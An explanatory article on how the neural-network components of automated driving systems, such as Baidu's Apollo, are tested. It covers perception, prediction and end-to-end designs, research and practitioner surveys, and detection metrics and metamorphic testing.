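# Testing the deep-learning components of automated driving systems

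## What does deep learning do in an automated driving system?

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the entire driving task, under stated conditions, without a human driver. Driverless taxis are the most familiar example. Nearly all such systems contain deep neural networks, which are programs that turn an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Programmers choose the layout of the layers, but training on large sets of examples determines the numbers inside them (the parameters). These networks find people and vehicles in camera images far better than hand-written rules did. However, an engineer cannot tell from the parameters what a network will output for an image outside its training data.

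How much the software is responsible for depends on the level of automation. The industry uses a scale from 0 to 5 published by SAE International, an engineering body, and summarised in *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). A Level 2 system steers and controls speed while a human driver stays responsible for safety. A Level 3 system does all the driving but needs a person ready to take over. A Level 4 system also handles its own failures, within a limited set of conditions. Level 5 has no such limits. Engineers call the conditions a system is designed for, including roads, weather and speeds, its operational design domain (ODD). The ODD also limits what testers have to cover. For example, a taxi service designed for one city's mapped streets in dry weather needs no tests on snow, as long as something reliably keeps the cars parked when it snows.

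### One pedestrian, step by step

A modular driving system consists of components, each with its own inputs and outputs. A learned component is one that contains a neural network. Apollo, the open-source system of the Chinese company Baidu, is a good example of a modular system because *A First Look at the Integration of Machine Learning Models* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2020) traces the route from sensor to decision through the source code of its version 5.0.

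The first step is sensing. Cameras record images, radar detects obstacles with radio waves, and lidar sends out laser pulses and builds a three-dimensional point cloud from the reflections. This step is mostly physics and signal processing and doesn't usually involve a neural network.

Neural networks are standard in perception, the step that turns raw sensor data into a list of objects. In Apollo 5.0, one network takes the camera picture and outputs each candidate object's position, size and orientation, along with one confidence score for whether the object exists and another for its class (such as vehicle or pedestrian). For lidar, ordinary code first uses a detailed map to remove points from buildings, and a second network gives each remaining point a probability of belonging to a real object. Code then groups the points into clusters. By default, it discards camera detections with a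 confidence below 0.4, and lidar clusters with a confidence below 0.1 or with fewer than three points.

That last rule matters for people far away. The density of lidar points drops sharply with distance, and the area a pedestrian fills in a camera image shrinks with the square of the distance (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2019, *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*). Apollo's lidar result omits a pedestrian who returns only two laser points, whatever the network computed for those points.

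Next, tracking code links detections from successive moments, so that the pedestrian becomes one object with a history. Apollo uses two classical methods for this. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best overall pairing of new detections with known objects, and the Kalman filter combines an object's expected motion with each new measurement. Similar code fuses the results from camera, lidar and radar. The perception system then outputs a message with the object's type, position, velocity, direction and recent path.

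The car must also work out its own position, a task called localisation, which Tang and colleagues count as part of perception. Software usually combines data from satellite positioning, motion sensors and lidar, and matches the lidar points against features in a high-definition map. Apollo 5.0 does not use a learned model for this step.

Prediction estimates where the pedestrian will be over the next few seconds, and neural networks are common here again. Apollo's code first ranks each object as caution, normal or ignorable. For each object that is not ignorable, it then picks a network suited to the object's type and the situation. For pedestrians, it uses a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries information from one time step to the next. The LSTM takes in the pedestrian's past positions and the number and positions of people nearby, and outputs a series of future positions.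 It includes nearby people because pedestrians walk differently when others are nearby.

Planning determines what the car will do. Tang and colleagues divide it into finding a route, for which classical path-search algorithms suffice; choosing a manoeuvre, such as following or changing lane; and computing a detailed path and speed. Some planners contain neural networks, but in Apollo 5.0 only perception and prediction do. Control converts the planned path into steering, throttle and brake commands, normally with feedback formulas that long predate deep learning.

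### Twenty-eight networks and the code between them

Peng and colleagues counted the learned models in Apollo 5.0 by searching its roughly 620,000 lines of source code for the file types in which the common training frameworks save networks. After removing duplicates and outdated files by hand, they had 28 models, for traffic lights, lanes, obstacles and the paths of other road users. Not all of them run at once. Camera-based obstacle detection has four alternative models, and developers select one in a configuration file. Lidar units with 16, 64 and 128 laser beams each need their own network.

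The links between the networks matter more than their number, because one network's errors can affect another. Sometimes one network's entire output is the next one's input. For example, a detector draws a box around each traffic light in an image, and another network classifies the colour inside each box. Other links are indirect. Apollo uses the lane network's output to calibrate the camera, then uses the calibrated camera to correct the positions of obstacles, so an error about a lane marking can shift a pedestrian's estimated position. Prediction combines a vehicle's recorded movement with the lane lines, so it inherits errors from two perception networks.

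Ordinary code runs at each of these connections. Some of it removes impossible results, such as a box with negative area, and some fills gaps. If the traffic-light network briefly outputs no colour, for example, code fills in the previous colour, following rules such as yellow never changing directly to green. Testing the network alone therefore does not measure what the vehicle acts on. The code can improve the network's result, as with the traffic light, or make it worse, as with the pedestrian with two laser points.

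Later designs have kept the pattern but changed the networks. According to *Moving Forward* (2024), a review of driving software and hardware, Apollo 9.0 has a newer lidar network and a revised camera network, but still uses separate models for obstacles, lanes and traffic lights, and a Kalman filter for fusion. Peldszus, Knopp and colleagues (2024) write in *Towards ML Integration* that a perception architecture easily has more than 30 models.

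### When a missed pedestrian becomes a collision

A component is safety-critical if its failure can lead to injury, which depends heavily on the components that use its output. If the camera network misses a pedestrian in a single picture, the tracker carries the person forward from earlier pictures, the lidar may still have a detection, and no harm results. If both the camera and lidar networks miss the pedestrian for two seconds, prediction receives no message about a person. Every component after perception then works as designed: planning computes a path through what appears to be empty road, and control follows that path accurately. At 50 kilometres an hour, the car travels about 28 metres in those two seconds.

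Detecting an object that isn't there is also dangerous. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) reports on workshops in which Swedish automotive engineers discussed a camera network for detecting animals. They wanted it to avoid false detections as well as missed animals, because needless emergency braking risks a collision from behind. Lowering a confidence threshold reduces misses but increases false detections, so no threshold eliminates both. Prediction can be safety-critical even when perception is faultless, because the system predicts no path for a correctly detected pedestrian whom the code ranks as ignorable.

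### One network for the whole task

An end-to-end network replaces the chain of components and maps sensor data directly to a trajectory or driving commands. In the simplest version, engineers train it on recorded human driving, with camera images as the input and the driver's steering and braking as the correct output. The network may have no internal representation that corresponds to a description such as "pedestrian, thirty metres, walking left".

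The argument for end-to-end design starts with the interfaces between components. Developers of a modular system tune each component to its own metric, but, as *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) argues, a better detection score may do little for the planner, and a predictor may output futures that the planner cannot use. Training the components together optimizes all of them for driving. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), another survey, describes an industry moving toward this approach. It reports that Rivian is developing large driving models from its fleet's data, and that Mercedes-Benz and Nvidia, working in partnership, are among the companies planning to put such technology into passenger cars from 2026. According to the survey, end-to-end networks are beginning to surpass modular software in performance and passenger comfort. Neither measure directly assesses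 rare, dangerous errors.

An end-to-end design removes the points where engineers could check intermediate results. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, said the company originally took a modular approach because it was easier to debug, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Tesla later replaced that code with an end-to-end design because its engineers found it hard to write down human values in driving as rules. The British company Wayve also trains one network for the entire driving task.

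Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, has taken a position between the two. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system that passes rich numerical representations between its parts and lets engineers train them all together, but also outputs objects, their attributes and the road layout explicitly. The company's onboard software chief, Srikanth Thirumalai, wrote in Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that it is reducing its number of models without merging them into a single black box. An independent onboard layer monitors every trajectory that the main system proposes. Thirumalai argued in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best models "still hallucinate". Waymo has a commercial interest in that view, since newer rivals hope that end-to-end training will let them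 catch up. The monitoring layer also needs testing, because it is itself a form of AI.

"End-to-end" is therefore a loose label. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* applies it even to systems with a lot of internal structure, as long as their training is organised around the final driving behaviour. It is more useful for a tester to know which intermediate outputs a system makes available and whether the vehicle uses them to drive.

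### Inputs, oracles and adequacy

Testing software requires inputs, a rule for deciding whether each output is right (the test oracle), and a measure of whether the set of tests is sufficient (the adequacy criterion). For example, a short program might compute a car's braking distance, *d* = *v*²/(2*a*), from its speed *v* and its deceleration *a*, using a lower value of *a* if the road is wet. The inputs are two numbers and a yes or no. The formula is the oracle, so at 14 metres a second and a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, the answer must be 14 metres. The code has one branch for dry roads and one for wet, so tests that run only the dry branch are not enough. A network that detects pedestrians has no comparably simple inputs, no formula that gives the right answer, and no separate branches for cases like wet and dry roads.

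An automated driving system has, for practical purposes, unlimited possible inputs. A colour picture of one million pixels holds three million values, each with 256 possible levels, so the number of possible pictures has more than seven million digits. Most would be noise, but nobody can list the ones that could come from a street. There are even more possibilities when the situation changes over time. Testers describe a driving situation as a scenario, which covers the road, the conditions, the road users and how all of these change. Tuncali and colleagues write the simulation of a scenario as a function, *y* = sim(*x*₀, *u*, *p*, *T*), where *x*₀ holds the starting positions and speeds, *u* the inputs that vary during the run, *p* fixed settings such as the light or the colour of a car, *T* the duration, and *y* the resulting movements. In their simplest example, one car follows another,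 and at each of 201 moments the driver in front has an acceleration between −1 and 1 and one of two driving modes. The modes alone allow 2²⁰¹ sequences, about 3 × 10⁶⁰.

Testers can handle the large input ranges of hand-written code by grouping inputs that the code treats the same way. For example, if the code applies the same formula to all speeds on a dry road, a few speeds can represent the rest. This is unsafe with a network, where a correct output for one picture does not guarantee a correct output for a very similar one. Researchers can easily construct small changes to a picture that lead to a wrong classification.

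The oracle is harder because no one has a full specification of "pedestrian". A rule would have to include a child half hidden by a parked van, a person in a wheelchair, someone in a carnival costume and someone bending down to tie a shoe, but exclude a life-size figure on a poster. Developers train a network because they cannot write this rule. For correct answers, they rely on boxes that people draw around every pedestrian in a set of pictures. This works only for labelled pictures, and it leaves open questions such as how much of a hidden person should count. In planning, slowing down, stopping and moving over may all be acceptable responses to the same pedestrian, so a departure from what a human driver did is not necessarily a fault. Partial substitutes for an oracle include metamorphic relations, which state how the outputs for two related inputs should compare.

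The usual measures of test adequacy count how much of the code the tests have run. Branch coverage, for instance, is the share of the possible outcomes of a program's either-or decisions that the tests have exercised. This is informative for written code because programmers use branches to handle different cases. But a neural network runs nearly the same multiplications and additions for every picture, with or without a person in it, so one test can execute almost all of the code while leaving almost all of the learned behaviour untested. Reading the parameters does not help either, since even AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that is small by present standards, has 60 million of them.

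Conventional measures of test coverage still apply to the code around the networks. Peng and colleagues found that Apollo's automated tests covered only 13.3% of branches and 21.5% of lines, though coverage was considerably higher for the perception code. These figures are for version 5.0 in 2020, when the system was still under active development.

### How the problem looked in 2018

The review by Borg and colleagues records when the car industry recognised all this. They held six workshops with automotive engineers, found 64 papers on the verification of safety-critical machine learning, and in the summer of 2017 surveyed 49 practitioners, of whom 20 worked mainly on cars and 14 in aerospace. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, required source code reviews and coverage measurements, but workshop participants could not say how either would apply to a deep neural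 network (DNN). The review's open questions included "What is sufficient coverage for a DNN?", which accuracy measure belongs in a requirement, and whether an engineer may treat a misclassification like a random hardware fault.

Of the 49 respondents, 29 agreed that their organisation regarded verifying learned features as particularly challenging, and 10 thought that their organisation was well prepared. Several papers identified writing requirements as a problem, but none of the solutions that Borg and colleagues collected from the literature addressed it. Survey respondents who rated requirements as an important challenge tended to rate test-case design as one too (a rank correlation of 0.71). This fits the oracle problem, since a tester cannot tell when a network has failed without a statement of what it should do. The respondents were volunteers, mostly European, and none claimed to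 be an expert in machine learning, so the results are weak evidence about anyone outside that group.

Researchers mostly proposed mathematical proof, control theory or statistics as remedies, whereas the practitioners who responded rated simulated test cases as the most promising. Workshop participants also favoured a "safety cage", a monitor that would recognise inputs unlike the training data and hand control to conventional software.

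### Components and systems, open and closed loops

A component test runs one part of the driving software by itself, while a system test runs all of it, in a simulator or in a vehicle. Tuncali and colleagues state requirements for both in signal temporal logic, a notation for how measured quantities must behave over time. For example, the perception component should correctly classify another road user within one second of the lidar being able to see it. A basic requirement for the whole system is that the car does not collide. Collisions are easier to judge than classifications because nobody needs to label anything, but a collision does not by itself show which component was at fault.

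Tests also differ in whether the output affects later inputs. In an open-loop, or offline, test, the inputs are recorded or fixed, so the output does not change them. In a closed-loop, or online, test, the system's actions move a real or simulated vehicle and so change what its sensors receive. Either kind can test a component or a whole system. Running a detector on labelled photographs is an open-loop component test. Having a planner drive a simulated car while the simulator supplies the true position of every road user is a closed-loop component test. Peng and colleagues ran much of Apollo in open loop when they replayed ten seconds of recorded driving through it. If the software had commanded full braking in the third second, the fourth second of the recording would still have shown the road from the original car's position.

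The same error can have very different effects in open-loop and closed-loop tests. In a closed loop, tracking, fusion and repeated measurement give the system many chances to recover from some errors, so Tuncali and colleagues warn that a picture that fools one network may have less effect on the vehicle. Other errors become worse. A steering error of a few centimetres per picture seems trivial in an open-loop test, where each new picture comes from a human driver's position in the middle of the lane. On the road, the errors add up, the car drifts towards the edge, and the network starts to receive views that were rare in its training data.

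## Which test methods have been used on which components?

Researchers have mostly tested whole automated driving systems rather than individual components. Tang and colleagues surveyed 181 papers from January 2015 to June 2022 and found that 54% concern whole systems and 22% concern perception. Planning, control and the other components each have a smaller share. To find the papers, the team searched titles in a computer-science bibliography, screened the 1,041 unique results by hand, followed citations forwards and backwards, and asked experts what was missing.

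### A different main method for each component

About 40 papers (22%) cover perception, and 23 of those cover adversarial attacks. In most of the 23, the tester looks for a change to an image or point cloud, usually a small one, that makes the network give a wrong output. In two, the tester instead plants misleading examples in the training data so that the network fails whenever a chosen pattern appears. The other perception papers address the oracle and adequacy problems. They propose automatic image labelling, metamorphic relations, temporal-logic rules, or measures of how much of a network or its operating conditions a set of tests has covered.

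The main method for planning is search-based testing, in which an optimiser varies the details of a scenario, such as another car's starting position and speed, to find a version that the planner handles badly. Planners are hard to test in isolation because their inputs come from perception and their output is only a reference for control, so testers use stand-alone planners or assume that perception and control work perfectly. Four of the eight search papers test the same planner, from an industrial partner, so they provide narrower evidence than four papers on different planners would.

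Prediction is nearly absent. Tang and colleagues class it under planning, but none of the 11 planning papers they discuss tests a network that predicts other road users' paths. *A survey of testing automated driving system* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does cite a 2022 paper by Zhang and colleagues on the adversarial robustness of trajectory prediction.

Only six papers propose ways to test the control component, two for each of three methods. In fault injection, testers feed in false signals, such as wrong satellite positions, and observe whether the vehicle stays safe. In sampling, they draw speeds and other settings from a probability distribution. In falsification, they search for a run that breaks a requirement written in temporal logic, using a score of how close each run came to breaking it to guide the search. Tang and colleagues say there are few papers partly because the control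 formulas are mature.

Up to 2022, researchers tested end-to-end networks mainly with the methods they used on perception, because the driving commands still depend on what the network extracts from its images. They altered billboards, road signs or markings in an image and checked whether the steering changed. More recent work relies more on dangerous traffic situations. *From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026) covers a selection of 16 papers on testing end-to-end systems. Eight use search or explicit constraints to find critical scenarios, four use reinforcement learning, two generative models and two adversarial changes to images or clothing.

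The table combines these reviews with an earlier one from 2021. "Main" marks the most common method for a component. A dash means the reviews describe no such use, though the method may still be suitable.

| Method | What the tester does | Perception | Planning | Control | End-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a reference | Compares the output with a label or an expected steering angle | used | – | – | used |
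| Adversarial attack | Alters an input so that the network gives a wrong output | main | – | – | main up to 2022 |
| Data poisoning | Plants misleading examples in the training data | used | – | – | – |
| Metamorphic testing | Changes an input and checks that the output changes, or stays the same, as it should | used | – | – | used |
| Formal monitoring | Checks a sequence of outputs against a rule in temporal logic | used | – | – | – |
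| Search-based testing | Uses an optimiser to find scenarios or inputs that cause failures | – | main | – | main in the 2026 selection |
| Reinforcement learning | Trains an agent, by trial and error, to change the traffic or surroundings until the system fails | – | – | – | used |
| Fault injection | Feeds in false signals and observes the vehicle's response | – | – | used | – |
| Sampling | Draws scenario settings from a probability distribution | – | – | used | – |
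| Falsification | Searches for a run that breaks a formal requirement | – | – | used | – |

Li and colleagues criticise most earlier surveys for concentrating on system-level tests in simulators and overlooking the characteristics, requirements and datasets of individual modules. Their survey covers test techniques, datasets and tools. It also includes firmware, the low-level software inside hardware devices, where a fault can disrupt the vehicle even if every neural network works correctly.

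### What testers report doing

Questionnaires reflect daily practice more closely than papers do. In *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 people who test automated driving systems, 80 of whom work on modular systems and 20 on end-to-end networks. About 60 test individual modules. Of these, 70% test perception, 65% planning and 27% (only about 16 people) control, and respondents could name more than one module. Planning is much more prominent in this survey than in the research literature, where it accounts for 11 of the 181 papers.

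Black-box testing is the most common method, used by about 60% of those who test modules, 90% of the roughly 40 people who test whole modular systems, and 65% of those who test end-to-end networks. Half of the end-to-end testers also report grey-box testing, which requires partial access to the system. Liao and colleagues suggest that these testers may be inspecting values at intermediate layers or estimating which parts of the input influenced an output.

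None of the 20 respondents who test end-to-end systems reported white-box testing. Liao and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of accessing the inner workings of such an integrated system. But white-box methods for these networks do exist, including UniAda, a 2024 attack that Liao and Zhang co-authored. Three quarters of the respondents work in research institutes, and the remaining five or so from industry are too few to show how companies test networks that they own and whose parameters they can read.

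The way participants were recruited also limits the survey's findings. Liao and colleagues used personal contacts and sent 5,200 emails to addresses found on GitHub. They received 206 responses, kept 90 complete, good-quality ones, and added ten from a pilot. This method favours academics and open-source developers, and 59% of the final sample work in research institutes. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that people on confidential commercial projects may be under-represented.

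Some of the published percentages are also hard to interpret. The paper reports that 52.73% of industry practitioners focus on real-world testing and 62.30% of academics use simulators, but neither figure corresponds to a whole number of people in groups of 41 and 59. Industry plausibly does more real-world testing than academia, since road tests are expensive, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

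In an earlier study with a similar sample, *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), Lou, Deng and colleagues interviewed one developer at each of ten companies, then sent out 1,978 questionnaires and analysed 100 complete replies. More than half of the replies came from universities or research institutes. Simulation was the most common form of testing (87%), followed by real-world testing (57%) and unit testing (52%).

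Lou and colleagues found that a unit test in automated driving usually checks a perception network, rather than a single function as in ordinary software. Developers measured accuracy, and half of the respondents also used task-specific measures. Two interviewees, for example, expected lane lines to be consistent between successive video frames. Testers can check this without labels, so it works as a simple metamorphic relation. Simulators were also useful for regression testing, which means rerunning old tests after a code change. One interviewee automatically reran a stored set of simulated scenarios without having to install each version in a car.

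### Where research and industry differ

In 2021 the main difference between practitioners and researchers was the kind of system they worked on. All ten of Lou and colleagues' interviewees, and 69% of their survey respondents, worked on modular systems. But when Lou and colleagues sorted 36 research papers into nine categories, end-to-end networks were a target in seven of them. Interviewees thought these networks handled complicated situations poorly and tended to overfit their training data.

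Industry has since become much more interested in end-to-end systems. Song and colleagues worked with 21 practitioners at a long-established car maker, and two of the four authors work for Volvo Cars. Four practitioners proposed 12 open questions about testing, and five rated them for importance and urgency. Two questions tied for the highest score, 4.4 out of 5: how the choice between modular and end-to-end design affects verification, and how to argue that the testing of an end-to-end system is complete. The credibility of simulation came next at 4.2. With only five raters, a one-point change by one person shifts a score by 0.2, so the exact order means little. However, all three questions about end-to-end systems scored at least 4.0.

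The literature addressed only part of what these practitioners wanted to know. Song and colleagues kept 17 papers from 1,389 search results: the 16 on generating critical scenarios and one on completeness. Generating critical scenarios can reveal failures, but it doesn't show when to stop testing. The method in the completeness paper selects scenarios from recorded driving by the skill they require, such as changing lane, and then generates plausible variations. Practitioners thought this paper was highly relevant, but they still did not know what coverage to aim for or how coverage relates to safety.

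Research on testing has also concentrated on road images, whereas only 8% of Lou and colleagues' respondents worked on systems that used nothing else. Over 68% worked on systems with at least three of four common sensor types. If a tester adds a pedestrian to the camera image, the lidar points must change to match, or the scene is impossible. In 2021, Lou and colleagues knew of no technique that made such matching changes. Li and colleagues cite a later method, MultiTest (2024), which inserts objects into the inputs of perception systems that combine several sensors.

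Academics and practitioners also favour different methods. In Liao and colleagues' survey, search-based testing of modules was more common in research institutes. At system level, 72% of testers used scenarios based on expert knowledge, and 60% of those testers came from industry. Of the people who raised attacks as a concern in follow-up answers, 84% did academic work.

Practitioners' reactions in Song and colleagues' workshop suggest reasons for this. They preferred scenarios based on real traffic, and already used similar statistical techniques to estimate the probability of rare failures. They also valued tests in which a collision is only just avoidable, because differences in performance are clearest there. They saw more practical value in some adversarial attacks than in others. They doubted that tiny changes to individual pixels resemble anything a camera would record, but found an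 adversarial pattern printed on a pedestrian's T-shirt highly relevant, since they had seen clothing colours cause perception to miss people.

Practitioners at one company found some useful methods too difficult to adopt. One method generates valid scenarios from a simulator's commands and looks for traffic violations, but engineers could not freely modify many of the company's scenarios, which were recordings. Other methods required several generative models in sequence. Practitioners also questioned reinforcement-learning methods that search for violations of any requirement, because the resulting scenarios may be unrealistic. These opinions come from a workshop where researchers presented the methods, not from trials on the company's software.

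### Why common use does not show fitness

Some methods are common because the materials are easy to obtain. An adversarial attack on perception may need only a public dataset and a downloadable trained detector. Tang and colleagues labelled 16 of the 23 attack papers as using recorded datasets, three as using simulation and four as using the real world. Industrial data is harder to get. An older review, *A Study on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, notes that companies rarely open their test data to researchers because field testing is so expensive. Most of the studies it covers build virtual environments or generate test inputs instead.

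Open simulators also influence which test methods researchers choose. CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, was the most popular among Liao and colleagues' respondents, who praised its flexibility, detailed urban scenes and open code. Physical tests take much longer to prepare. Two of Lou and colleagues' interviewees said that setting up and running scenarios on a closed track often took two weeks to a month. A researcher with a small budget therefore has good reason to choose simulation, even when a track test would give a better answer.

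What gets published also distorts the count. Tang and colleagues included only papers that proposed a test method or metric, and left out papers on the engineering of test facilities. A company that reruns thousands of labelled images after every software change may find many faults without adding a paper to the count. Attacks are probably also easier to publish than routine tests, because a successful attack gives a definite result, while tests that find no fault may show only that the tests were weak.

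Neuron coverage is the share of a network's units that a set of tests activates. Tang and colleagues describe it and its variants as a mainstream substitute for code coverage. However, Lou and colleagues cite experiments by Harel-Canada and colleagues in which higher neuron coverage led to fewer detected defects and made the test inputs less natural.

Few papers address planning, but the components that get the most research aren't necessarily the ones that cause the most trouble on the road. According to Tang and colleagues, Boggs and colleagues analysed disengagements in California, the occasions when a human driver has to take over, and attributed 41% of them to planning discrepancies, a category that includes localisation errors. The analysis doesn't show how dangerous the errors were, but it gives no reason to think that planning needs little testing.

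Testers' satisfaction with their methods is weak evidence too. In Liao and colleagues' survey, 79% of perception testers rated their current methods positively, compared with 63% of control testers. But a tester can be satisfied with a method that misses faults, because the tester doesn't see those faults until something else reveals them. A fairer comparison would apply several methods to the same component with the same known faults, measure how many faults each method detects and what resources it needs, and check whether the failures also occur on the road. The practitioners who worked with Song and colleagues asked for a common framework for such comparisons.

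## How is learned perception tested?

A perception test has three parts: the conditions in which the network runs, a reference that lists what was there, and a criterion for passing. If a company requires its network to find pedestrians at dusk, the conditions might be 500 recorded dusk scenes, the reference a list of everyone in them, and the criterion that the network finds at least 99% of the people within 40 metres. A weakness in any part makes the result unreliable. For example, if the reference omits a woman standing behind a parked van, the test will not count missing her as an error.

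Most perception tests are open-loop. Testers record raw sensor data once and run each new version of the network on the same recording, which takes few resources and makes the versions comparable. But the recording comes from particular sensors in particular positions on the car, so a good result may not hold for another camera or mounting.

The conditions that make perception difficult differ between sensors. Tang and colleagues note that software often finds lanes and traffic lights in camera images, but combines camera, radar and lidar data to detect objects. Shadows and bright sunlight disturb cameras more than lidar, so recordings made when the sun is low can be hard for a camera network and easy for a lidar network.

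### Comparing boxes with labels

The basic method compares the network's boxes with boxes that people have drawn. KITTI, a widely used public dataset, contains 7,481 labelled pairs of camera images and lidar point clouds. For each labelled object, the tester looks for an output box in about the same place. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that the predicted box *P* and the labelled box *L* share, divided by the total area that they cover:

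IoU = area(*P* ∩ *L*) / area(*P* ∪ *L*)

*MultiTest* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) counts an object as detected if the IoU is above 0.5. Suppose a pedestrian's label is a box 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the network outputs a box of the same size 10 pixels to the right. The boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6 and the pedestrian counts as detected. If the output is 20 pixels to the right, the IoU falls to 0.33 and the detection fails.

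Lidar networks output three-dimensional boxes, and the same formula applies to volumes. The threshold is then quite strict. For a car 4 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, an error of one metre lengthways and 30 centimetres sideways gives an IoU of about 0.45, even if the height and heading are exactly right.

Recall is the share of real objects that the network finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are real. If a set contains 1,000 pedestrians and the network outputs 950 boxes, 900 of them correct, recall is 90% and precision about 95%. Both depend on the confidence threshold, so researchers often report average precision (AP), which covers all thresholds. The version that Gao and colleagues use takes 40 evenly spaced recall levels *r*, finds the best precision that the network reaches at each level or above, and averages the results:

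AP = (1/40) × Σ*ᵣ* max{precision(*r*′) : *r*′ ≥ *r*}

AP is useful for ranking networks, but it has no natural pass mark and combines different kinds of error in one score. Gao and colleagues therefore count three kinds separately: missed objects, which no output box touches; false detections, which are output boxes that touch no labelled object; and location errors, where an output box and a labelled object overlap too little.

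The confidence scores need their own test because later code, such as Apollo's filter for weak detections, relies on them. Testers group detections by confidence and count how many in each group are real. If only 70% of the detections with a confidence between 80% and 90% are real, the network is overconfident. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of detections in each group.

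Scores for single pictures also ignore when the errors occur. One network might miss a pedestrian in every tenth picture, and another might miss her for two whole seconds out of twenty. Both have a recall of 90%, but tracking code can bridge the first network's gaps much more easily. A common tracking score, multiple object tracking accuracy, adds identity switches, where the software mistakes one tracked person for another:

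MOTA = 1 − (misses + false detections + identity switches) / number of labelled objects

MOTA counts these errors over the whole recording, so it too gives the same value whether the misses are scattered or consecutive. Testers who care about continuous gaps need to measure their length directly.

### Where the reference comes from

People usually label recordings from the same sensors they are testing. These labels work for checking a network against what it could have inferred from its input, but they are a poor check on the sensor, because a person the camera never recorded will also be missing from the labels. Drone footage solves part of this problem, though trees and bridges hide other people from the drone.

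Radar is particularly difficult to test because labellers cannot recognise a pedestrian in a radar signal as they would in a photograph. Suppliers also often keep the sensor's software secret, so a tester sees only the final list of objects. One solution is to equip another car with motion sensors and a corrected satellite receiver, which can give its position to within a few centimetres, and compare that position with the radar's list. Only road users with this equipment can serve as a reference, and buildings disturb the satellite signal. Pedestrians can carry the equipment in a backpack, but the backpack changes how they appear in the other sensors' data.

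A labelled set with a good reference can reveal missed objects, false detections and position errors, but only in the conditions it contains. Developers also weaken the test if they run it after every change, because they gradually choose the versions that suit those pictures.

### Why one average is not enough

A network can have a good overall score and still often miss a particular group of people. Suppose it finds 95% of the 900 pedestrians shown in daylight in a test set, but only half of the 100 shown at night. Its overall recall is still 90.5%. The Lamarr Institute's *An Approach to Granular Testing of Deep Neural Networks* gives a similar example of a pedestrian network that scores 80% overall but may perform much worse on some parts of the data. The institute proposes examining results by features that people can understand.

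Testers record more about each person than the bounding box. Lidar gives the distance, and the recording time and weather indicate the lighting. A labeller can estimate how much of the body is visible and note whether the person is walking, cycling or using a wheelchair. Testers then calculate recall for each group and for important combinations, such as partly hidden children at dusk.

Even if the network finds all 30 people in a small group, its true miss rate for that group could still be nearly 10%. Thirty pictures of the same person from one second of video provide even less evidence because they are nearly identical.

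Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues explain in *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets* that a team cannot collect pictures of every combination of clothing, body size, time of day, intersection, background and weather. Ten features with four values each give more than a million combinations. Combinatorial testing instead covers every combination of values within each small group of features. In this example, a few dozen well-chosen pictures can contain every possible pair of values. Testing pairs can find a fault that occurs only when it is dark and raining, but may miss one that also requires an umbrella.

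It also assumes that a few pictures can represent a combination of conditions, but a network that detects one person in rain at night may miss another in the same conditions.

In *Testing Deep Learning-based Visual Perception for Automated Driving*, Heinzemann of Bosch concludes that testers need several diverse test sets, each with a specific purpose. Separate sets make sense because the purposes conflict. A set for estimating how often a network fails should have the same mix of conditions as the road, with few wheelchair users and little fog, while a set for finding out whether the network works for wheelchair users in fog should contain many such cases. If a tester merges the two, the average result measures neither the failure rate on the road nor the network's performance on wheelchair users in fog.

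*Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) describes how to build a test set that targets suspected faults. The tester chooses a measure of data quality linked to a type of defect, such as how many combinations of conditions the set covers. If the value is too low, the tester adds pictures, runs the network on them and checks whether its performance drops, which would indicate a weakness. The tester can then repeat the process with another measure. A person still needs to review the combinations suggested by a coverage tool, since some might be implausible, such as a scene with sun, snow and a rainbow.

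Sahu and Carlan tried this on two networks, one that recognises stop signs and one that marks railway tracks in images. They started from public datasets, including 8,500 railway pictures. Both networks performed worse on the enlarged sets, as intended. The lower scores show that the added pictures were hard for the networks, but not how often the networks would fail in service, because Sahu and Carlan selected pictures for their difficulty.

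### Metamorphic relations

Labels are expensive, and no dataset contains every street in every kind of weather. Metamorphic testing avoids new labels by comparing the network's outputs for an original input and a changed one. For example, adding fog to a picture must not move a car that the network has already detected. If *f*(*x*) is the list of detected boxes for picture *x*, the relation is:

for every nearby car box *B* in *f*(*x*), there is a car box *B*′ in *f*(fog(*x*)) with IoU(*B*, *B*′) > 0.5

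The tester runs the network on the original picture, adds fog, runs the network again and looks for a matching box. The relation serves as the oracle. The word "nearby" is necessary because real fog hides distant objects. In a standard model of fog, the colour *I* that reaches the camera is a mixture of the object's own colour *J* and the colour of the fog *A*:

*I* = *J* × *e*^(−β*d*) + *A* × (1 − *e*^(−β*d*))

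Here *d* is the distance and β is the density of the fog. If β is 0.03 per metre, a car at 20 metres keeps about 55% of its contrast, but one at 100 metres keeps only 5%. A person might not see the second car either, so its disappearance from the output is not clearly a fault. Testers can base the limit on studies of how much an image can change before people stop recognising an object.

A violation of the relation can show that the network depends too heavily on light, weather or background. However, the relation checks only consistency, so the test passes if the network misses a pedestrian in both pictures. The test also fails when fog removes a false detection, although that change is arguably an improvement.

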